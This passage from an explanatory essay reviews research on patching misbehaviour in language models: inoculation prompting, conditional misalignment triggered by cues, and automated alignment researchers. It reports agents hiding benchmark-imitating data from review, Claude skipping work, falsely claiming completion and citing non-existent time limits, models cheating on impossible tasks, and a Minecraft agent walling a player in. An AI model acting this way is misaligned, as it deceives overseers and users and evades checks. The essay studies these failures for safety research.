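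This result shows that a patch can be too narrow even when the model doesn't find a new strategy, since the old misbehaviour continued in agentic tasks. Arbital's account of context disasters assumes that the model becomes more capable after the patch, but that wasn't necessary here. The original tests had drawn from only one of the two barrels in Arbital's analogy, and the developers could have tested agentic tasks, the other barrel, straight away.

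Another method, inoculation prompting, worked more widely. During training, the developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. They later test it without that statement. The method is meant to stop cheating from affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. It isn't a ban, and it doesn't stop the model learning to cheat in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier training on ordinary text links cheating with being generally bad, and that giving permission interrupts this link. Similarly, a child who lies in a bluffing game has no reason to become less honest with friends.

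Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's models by 75 to 90 per cent, and that the company has started using the technique to train Claude. This suggests that developers can sometimes limit the damage from misbehaviour without knowing every form the damage could take.

### What a model says about a fix

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and its instructions included hints about both tricks.

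By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost all the time. They also became more misaligned on other tests, which included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on those other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. After this training, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently.

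After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than the models that were not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, while the other models' runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. One group had four runs and the other had five, so there are 126 ways to divide the nine scores. If the documents made no difference, the probability that all of its runs would score higher than all of the others is 1/126, or about 0.008.

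Developers who checked this fix by questioning the model would have thought it had worked. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning made models adopt that style after they learned to cheat. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model and one set of coding tasks. A larger or better-designed set of documents might still work.

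Inoculation prompting has had mixed results. Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran another replication and found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar settings

Evans's group looked for misalignment that ordinary tests miss. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. When asked for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time.

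The group called this conditional misalignment because the misbehaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the original training. They found it after several remedies proposed by others.

| Training | Misaligned answers in ordinary tests | Cue from the original training | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with helpful chat | Below 0.4% | Answer formatted as Python code | 22.3% |
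| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful chat examples | Close to 0 | Answer formatted as Python code | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Close to 0 | Question presented as material for a class | 7.1% |

The cues were harmless in themselves, and the questions had nothing to do with writing insecure code. The resulting misbehaviour was much broader than the original training and included malicious advice and deception.

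The row with 10,000 helpful examples is the most relevant to patching, because the researchers trained the model on good behaviour after the misalignment had appeared. This removed nearly all of the misalignment. The model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, or about once in 240 answers, and only when given the right cue. That could still matter in a widely used product. Evans told Qureshi that with a billion monthly users, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour would affect many people. The larger figures in the table come from mixing good and bad data or changing how users asked for the code, so they don't show how much misbehaviour survives later training.

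Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the original training changes both a model's general tendencies and its behaviour in particular contexts. Training on helpful chat reverses the general change but may have less effect on a habit tied to code, because the chat examples don't contain that cue. On this explanation, the fix has worked only in some contexts. That is a different failure from the nearest unblocked strategy, because it involves no search for a permitted way to be harmful when someone mentions fishing, and the harmful answers earn the model no reward.

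An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behaviour it was meant to suppress. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, along with many harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. The model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained new versions with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, most of these versions called themselves Hitler in no more than 1 per cent of answers, but with it they did so almost every time.

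Less predictably, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the Hitler persona back in many answers. A developer might have added that sentence as a further patch. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to its wording brought the persona back.

Anthropic's success with inoculation may be partly due to its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs, usually with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using models trained to answer trivia questions wrongly. When given the inoculation prompt again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and about 12 per cent if it had learned from its own. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that came with reasoning reduced the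 rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

These were small experiments with deliberately bad data and no reinforcement learning, so they are a poor guide to how often conditional misalignment occurs in released models. The researchers also knew which cues to try. Developers who don't know what was wrong with their training data would find it much harder to identify those cues.

### Fixes that worked on new tests

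The developers in the previous section tried one fix after another and kept the first that passed their tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did this kind of search. For each of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

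The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure at once. For each benchmark, the evaluation measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 75 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 50 per cent. This made it harder to win with a fix that worked in only one setting.

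For every failure, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For reward hacking, the agents' benchmarks included a 2024 test of whether a model tampers with the rubric that grades it, and the hidden benchmark used text adventure games in which reward conflicts with ethics. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI invented new scenarios to provoke each failure, the new models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

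This is the clearest evidence here of fixes that generalized. It counts against the assumption that a patch covers only the cases its wording names, at least when developers define a failure through several different tests. When the agents improved only one benchmark, the results did not generalize, so the number and variety of tests seem to matter a great deal. Armstrong similarly hoped that enough varied patches would teach a robot the reason for them.

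According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison favours the automated researchers because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues also point out that choosing the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure exaggerates the automated researchers' result.

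The fixes lowered the final models' scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These methods still passed the rule against damaging general abilities, because it would reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Some of the agents also looked for ways around their own rules, which prohibited any use of benchmark data and required another AI to approve each method's code. In 10 of 1,601 attempts, an agent made training examples that copied a benchmark's format and tried to avoid detection. One planned to describe such examples as generic. This is close to the nearest unblocked strategy, because the imitation could raise the score for much the same reason as the forbidden data. None of the 10 attempts came near the top of the rankings.

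In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had received only part of its safety training. The agent had to reduce all ten failures without making any significantly worse. In about 60 hours, it found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released version's 72 per cent.

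Two of Yudkowsky's assumptions remain largely untested. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could restore habits that a fix had weakened. Each larger model received its own training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model becomes more capable after developers fix it. The agents also worked only on failures that people already know how to measure.

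### An agent that stopped early

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, describes misbehaviour that developers had not trained away. When the author gave Claude Opus 4.5 a large, loosely specified task, it often skipped the harder parts and then claimed to have finished. The author tried several ways to prevent this.

| What the author added | What the model did |
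|---|---|
| Instructions to work thoroughly and resist stopping early | Often stopped early anyway |
| A checklist to complete before finishing | Fixed some problems, then skipped the remaining steps |
| A second AI to check for missing work | Cited time limits that didn't exist |
| A rule that it must state it had completed the checklist | Sometimes made the statement when it was false |
| Orders to fix problems instead of just recording them | Did so more often, but not always |

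Of all the evidence from trained models, this looks most like Yudkowsky's table of patches. The model's responses differed, but each ended the work while making it appear complete, which fits the assumption that one criterion survives the patch. However, the patches were only instructions and checks, so they left the network unchanged. Further training might have weakened whatever made the model stop.

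The author doubts that the model had a single, coherent goal. Redwood Research attributes the behaviour mostly to habits that earned reward in training, particularly on tasks that are hard to grade. Such habits can produce a series of excuses without any plan. The post describes one person's experience of using the models for unusually difficult work, and gives no counts. The author eventually found a combination of checks that mostly solved the problem but slowed the work.

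Explicit bans had a similar partial effect on cheating by Opus 4.6. Simulating some of the steps can be useful when building a computer exploit, for instance, but the author found that models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a complete success. Spelling out what counted as cheating and reviewing the work regularly often prevented the worst cases but left milder exaggeration. That exaggeration probably existed before the ban, so this may be another case of a patch leaving a neighbouring behaviour in place.

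### Whether newer models cheat less

Some people who follow this research are much more optimistic. They point out that developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, yet models have become better at doing what developers intend and seem to cheat less with each release. Models also often admit to cheating when asked. On this view, training on human text gives models a good grasp of right and wrong, and developers need only correct the remaining errors.

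Redwood Research partly agrees. Its post says that blatant reward hacking was probably much worse in earlier models, and gives a 70 per cent chance that the problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year. But it also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

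Progress between releases is hard to measure because misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Suppose a model cheats on 2 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. On a test with 50 of each, it cheats 16 per cent of the time. If a new model finds half of the hard tasks easy, its rate falls to 9 per cent, even if it cheats just as often on the tasks it still finds hard. Users who then give it harder work may see the old rate again. A fair comparison would therefore need both a fixed set of tasks and a set that becomes harder as models improve.

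Anthropic's own evidence is mixed. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and suggested that better training environments were responsible. But its pre-release tests had not shown misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the same behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

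Redwood Research expects similar misbehaviour to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. Methods like those of Chen and colleagues need a benchmark to improve, so they would be hardest to apply to these tasks.

### Do language models show edge instantiation?

The optimists also argue that language models rarely choose the extreme solutions that Yudkowsky predicted. If a teacher asks a chatbot for a timetable that will raise exam scores, it will probably suggest one that a person might have written, with breaks. One explanation is that learning from human text keeps a model close to normal behaviour, somewhat as a quantilizer's base distribution does. Even people who accept this explanation are unsure whether it would apply to a system that could invent very unusual plans.

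Agents provide some counterexamples. In Minecraft, Claude Sonnet reportedly took apart someone's house after a request to collect wood. When a player asked for protection, it kept moving to the player's position and building walls around them, which kept the monsters out but also stopped the player from moving. The first case may just show that the model didn't recognise the house. The second fits edge instantiation better, because the model increased the player's safety by taking away their freedom to move, which the request didn't mention. In either case, the player could have added an exception beforehand, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

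Training can also produce an extreme result that can't be seen in any single answer. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model on story preferences without penalties, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Someone who read only one would notice nothing odd, because stories set in space are ordinary. The learned policy produced less varied stories because the reward model scored each one separately and so did not reward variety.
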